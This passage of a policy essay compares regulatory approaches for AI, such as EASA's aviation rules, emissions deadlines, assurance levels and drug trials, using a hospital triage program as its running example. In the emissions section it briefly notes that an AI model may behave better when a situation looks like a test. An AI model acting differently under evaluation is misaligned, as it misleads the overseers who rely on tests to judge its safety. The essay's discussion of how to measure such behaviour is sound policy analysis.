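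The British government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the standard is still largely untried.

### Permit only the uses the evidence covers

Aviation regulators allow a system to do only what its maker can support with evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules for AI on this basis in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency wants the rules to support a "comprehensive AI-trustworthiness regulatory framework". EASA wrote the proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

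EASA's proposal sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 (assistance), a person makes the decision and carries it out. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the system can choose and perform actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The proposal does not cover Level 3, in which the system acts with little or no human involvement. It also leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

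The technical ideas come from a March 2024 concept paper that EASA made the basis of its rulemaking. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate. For a visual system that guides pilots during landing, one of the paper's worked examples, these might include paved runways, daylight, a range of altitudes, and a minimum visibility. The developer then writes a more detailed version for the machine-learning part, covering factors such as image brightness and viewing angle. This version must also cover combinations of conditions, because low sun and wet tarmac may cause trouble together even if neither does alone.

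These conditions determine what data the developer needs. If the system will operate at dusk, the training and test images must include enough landings at dusk. The airline can also use the conditions to see when it should not use the system, and incoming data can be checked against them during a flight.

EASA calls the next part learning assurance. Engineers assure traditional aviation software largely by tracing requirements down to the code, which doesn't work when nobody writes the rule the system follows. Learning assurance instead examines how the system learned. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system reaches a stated level of performance, even on new data and under small disturbances. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA adds that training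 and test data must be independent of each other and traceable to their sources, and that operators must watch for deviations in service.

EASA also restricts which machine-learning components developers can try to prove safe. Aviation components are graded from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Because the agency has little experience with the new methods, its concept paper initially excludes machine-learning components graded A or B. Those that learned from unlabeled data are allowed only at grades D and E. The model must also be frozen when the agency approves it, so it can't keep learning in flight.

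The paper warns that current technology may fall short of some of the objectives it sets, and that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", in which case they must deal with the remaining risk in other ways. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) asks for explanations fit for their context and for evidence proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. It also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Weak evidence therefore restricts how a system may be used but does not lower the safety target.

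At the hospital, this approach would allow a frozen version of the program to advise nurses about adults, but not about small children until the maker had tested it on many more of them. The hospital would also have to stop using the program if patients began to differ from those in the test, for example during an epidemic of a new disease. The program might explain its advice by showing which measurements were abnormal and warning nurses when a patient fell outside the tested conditions. Under a very strict copy of the aviation limits, the program would probably fall in a grade that EASA excludes, because a missed heart attack can kill, unless an independent check by a nurse made its failures less serious.

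People disagree about whether EASA's proposal is too permissive or too strict. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports a worry that the cost of compliance could slow development. Andrew Mitchell, who runs training at a flight school, says in Halldale's article that EASA does not expect any Level 2 system to be approved before 2035.

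In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) also raises a practical objection, that the framework gives developers limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about a particular network. The rules also have no track record yet. EASA planned a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation law, and in June it published further draft guidance that extends to advanced automation and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

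The main difficulty in applying this rule to AI in general is defining the limits of a system's use. A runway camera has one use, but a general-purpose chatbot has no definite list of uses, so applying the rule strictly would mean either banning the chatbot or splitting it into many narrow products.

### Set a target and a deadline

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from 1975 to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, and set a similar target for nitrogen oxides for 1976. Carmakers did not know how to meet these targets when Congress set them, an approach lawyers call technology forcing. Congress based the targets on what it thought public health needed and left the method to the companies, which said the deadline was impossible.

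They were partly right. The Environmental Protection Agency first refused to extend the deadline, but a court made it reconsider, and it granted a year's delay with weaker interim limits. Congress allowed further delays and in 1977 relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. New cars did not have to meet the original nitrogen oxides target until 1994, 18 years late. But most new cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and manufacturers met the targets for the other two pollutants in the early 1980s. Without the impossible deadline, they would probably have taken much longer.

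The same method can fail badly. In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use rapidly rising amounts of ethanol made from grasses and wood. Almost nobody managed to produce it commercially, and refiners had to buy credits for not using fuel that was barely available, which is close to the injustice Fuller described. In 2013 a federal court threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's forecast of how much would be available, ruling that it was designed to encourage producers rather than to be accurate.

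Two differences may explain the results. Chemists already knew that a catalyst could clean exhaust, so the carmakers had mostly engineering left to do. Anyone could also measure a car's emissions by attaching equipment to its tailpipe.

A deadline would suit the triage program's problem with small children. A regulator could require programs to miss no more than 4 percent of urgent patients under five by 2030, or stop being used on that age group. The maker knows roughly what it needs, which is records from more hospitals, and a test with enough cases could show whether it had succeeded. A deadline for explaining every decision would be much riskier, because there is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is true. Companies would probably produce fluent explanations and say they had met the target.

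Even a good measurement can be gamed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can similarly behave better when a situation looks like a test, even if nobody intended it to. A regulator that sets targets for such models needs to measure them in ordinary use as well.

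A deadline also needs a believable penalty. If the program saves 40 patients a year from a dangerous wait, few officials will want to switch it off because its explanations missed the deadline. Companies know this, and since the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, they may expect more time.

### Require progress above a fixed minimum

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, recognizes rights to food, housing, health and education. Many governments can't afford to fulfill all of these at once, so the treaty requires each state to use the maximum of its available resources to achieve them progressively.

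By itself this could excuse almost anything, so in 1990 the UN committee that monitors the treaty added some fixed requirements. A state must begin taking deliberate steps at once and may not discriminate. If many people lack essential food, basic health care or shelter, the committee presumes that the state is in breach unless it can show that it made every effort. A state also needs a strong justification for any deliberate step backward.

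South African courts have tested a similar duty in the country's constitution. Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people living on a sports field after being evicted. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government's housing program was unreasonable because it did nothing for people in desperate need. The court declined to set a minimum that everyone could claim immediately, saying it lacked the information. The judgment changed housing policy, but Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

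This structure fits explainability better than a deadline does. The fixed minimum could require the hospital to do what it already can: tell patients that a program helped sort them, record the program's inputs and result, let a nurse overrule it, and rerun it with a changed input when someone disputes a decision. Above that minimum, the program's maker would have to show improvement each year. For example, it could state which measurements mattered most in a sample of cases, change them, and report how often the result changed as its explanation predicted.

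The rule against going backward would matter when the maker updates the program. A new version might miss 3 percent of urgent patients instead of 4 but be harder to explain. The maker could probably justify that trade-off, but would have to do so openly.

The weakness is that someone has to judge whether progress is fast enough, and the company usually knows more about this than the regulator. "Maximum available resources" is also awkward to apply to companies, since a small firm and a frontier developer could owe very different amounts of effort for the same product. As Grootboom's case showed, a duty to make progress may do little for a person who needs help now. The fixed minimum protects patients much more reliably than the promise of improvement.

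### State the level of confidence

Accountants use two levels of assurance under international standards to tell people how far to rely on a statement that nobody can verify completely. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor tests enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fair in all material respects. Limited assurance takes much less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't make sense. The auditor then says only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

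The distinction lets lawmakers ask for a modest check before a demanding one is practical. When the EU made large companies report on their environmental and social effects, it required limited assurance at first and planned to consider reasonable assurance later. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the second step to reduce costs, which suggests that a temporary lower level can become permanent.

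An auditor could give each claim about the triage program its own level of assurance. The auditor could rerun the test on records the maker had never seen to give reasonable assurance that the program misses fewer than 6 percent of urgent adults. The auditor might give only limited assurance that the program treats ethnic groups alike, after checking the maker's method and looking for obvious gaps, and could decline to give any assurance that the program's explanations state the real reasons.

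A hospital would learn much more from this than from a single "trustworthy" label. The maker would also find it hard to complain that the rule was impossible, since the auditor is only reporting what the evidence supports. The proposed certificates for good outcomes would need something similar, because evidence about a program's effects on patients will usually be weaker than evidence about its error rate.

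But someone still has to decide whether limited assurance about fairness is enough for the hospital to use the program. Readers may also miss the difference between limited assurance and the higher level, because "nothing has come to our attention" sounds reassuring to people who don't know how little the auditor looked at. Even the higher level can fail. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audit opinions for years before it admitted in 2020 that 1.9 billion euros probably did not exist. Financial auditors have a century of agreed methods, while AI auditors are still working theirs out. In both fields, the company being audited usually pays the auditor.

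### Withhold permission until safety is shown

Medicines are the best-known case of a product that cannot legally be sold until its maker has shown that it works. A 1962 American law required new drugs to be approved before sale and required substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that they are effective. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative and compare the outcomes.

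The rule removed many useless products. Regulators reviewed the drugs they had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 they had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 ineffective. The rule also had a downside. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half since the change. Other economists replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would not have been worth having. After protests by people with AIDS, the agency created a faster route in 1992 that lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence if it completes further trials afterwards.

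Medicine offers a precedent for using systems that nobody can explain. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how they make people unconscious. Regulators approve drugs like these because trials show their effects. The same reasoning would let a hospital use an unexplained triage program after a good trial, although patients can refuse a drug more easily than they can refuse triage.

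The trial would need to be large because few patients are urgent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 6 to 4 percent, researchers would need about 1,860 urgent patients with the program and as many without it. Since urgent patients are 4 percent of arrivals, the trial would have to include about 93,000 patients, which would take one hospital nearly two years. Ten hospitals of the same size could finish in about ten weeks.

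Such a trial is quite feasible, and it would answer questions that old records can't, such as whether nurses would rely on the program too much or write their notes differently once they knew a program was reading them. But a drug stays the same after approval, while the maker of a program may want to update it every month. Requiring a new trial for each version would discourage improvements, but if no new trials were required, a well-tested program could gradually turn into an untested one. Regulators could ask for a full trial of the first version and smaller checks afterwards, with a new trial if the results moved outside a stated range.

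### Which rule suits which requirement?

These rules can work together, and the hospital would probably need several. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can measure the property and whether anyone knows how to improve it.

| Requirement | Rule that fits best | What the triage program would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match a competent human | Miss no more urgent patients than rested nurses do |
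| Safety | Reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Have a nurse look again at patients marked as able to wait |
| Robustness | Permit only the uses the evidence covers | Stay frozen, and advise only on adults like those in the test |
| Human oversight | Withhold permission until it is shown | Pass a trial in which nurses catch a set share of planted errors |
| Equal performance for children | Target and deadline | Miss no more than 4 percent of urgent patients under five by 2030 |
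| Explainability | Progress above a minimum | Rerun disputed cases now, and improve tested explanations each year |
| Effects on waiting times and staff | Stated confidence | Publish what is known, and how firmly |

The table leaves out records and notice to patients because they need none of these devices. The hospital can keep a log and put up a sign today, so a regulator can require both outright. Lawmakers shouldn't soften easy duties like these along with the difficult ones, as they sometimes do, because the easy duties make it possible to check the harder ones later.

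The pairing for accuracy is the most debatable. If rested nurses miss only 3.5 percent, the table would keep the program out of a hospital whose nurses actually miss 6 percent. I am inclined to let such a hospital use it as an adviser, with a nurse taking the second look, while the maker works toward the stricter figure.

### Where supporters of precaution and of faster adoption disagree

Advocates of strict precaution would mostly withhold permission or allow only narrow uses. Advocates of faster adoption prefer to compare AI with humans, or to require only precautions that are worth their cost. Some want no special rules for AI. They argue that legislators can't predict a new technology, that large companies will shape any detailed rules to suit themselves, and that courts can apply ordinary negligence law to whatever goes wrong.

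Part of this disagreement is about probabilities. If the triage program does as well in use as it did on old records, the hospital misses 40 more patients for each year it waits. But programs can do much worse in practice, as Epic's sepsis tool did. Suppose the only other possibility is that the program misses 10 percent of urgent patients, or 200 a year, which is 80 more than the nurses miss. Using it at once then reduces the expected number of missed patients only if the chance that it will match its test results is above two thirds. One person might put that chance at 90 percent and another at 50, and they would reach opposite conclusions even if they shared the same values.

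A small pilot can settle much of this. In six months, about 1,000 urgent patients would arrive at one hospital, and the nurses would miss about 60 of them. The program would miss about 40 if the test was right and about 100 if it was not, a difference too large to overlook. The worst likely result is 40 additional missed patients, and fewer if nurses recheck the patients the program marks as able to wait. Both sides should be able to accept that, provided the hospital really would stop using the program if the results were bad.

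Other parts of the disagreement would remain after any pilot. Supporters of faster adoption point out that officials get blamed for harm from a product they approved, but rarely for harm that a delayed product would have prevented, so they tend to be too cautious. Supporters of precaution answer that those who gain from a quick release seldom bear the risk. They also give more weight to irreversible harm. For example, if nurses lose the skill of sorting patients after ten years with the program, the hospital can't simply switch it off.

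Negligence law is a weak substitute for advance rules in this example. A family whose relative died after a four-hour wait would have to show that the hospital or the maker was careless, and that an earlier examination would have saved him. They could hardly do so without records that no court had ordered anyone to keep. Liability works better alongside a duty to keep those records.

The two sides are furthest apart on frontier models, because these have no real equivalent of a pilot at one hospital. A developer can release a model to a few customers first, but it can't learn from a small, reversible accident how likely a large one is, and it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. The American bills on frontier AI differ on who has to make the case before a release, for much the same reason. People who think a catastrophe is a serious possibility will want the developer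 to show that a model is safe before releasing it, even if the wait is long, while those who think one very unlikely will see that demand as an impossible law of the kind Fuller warned against.
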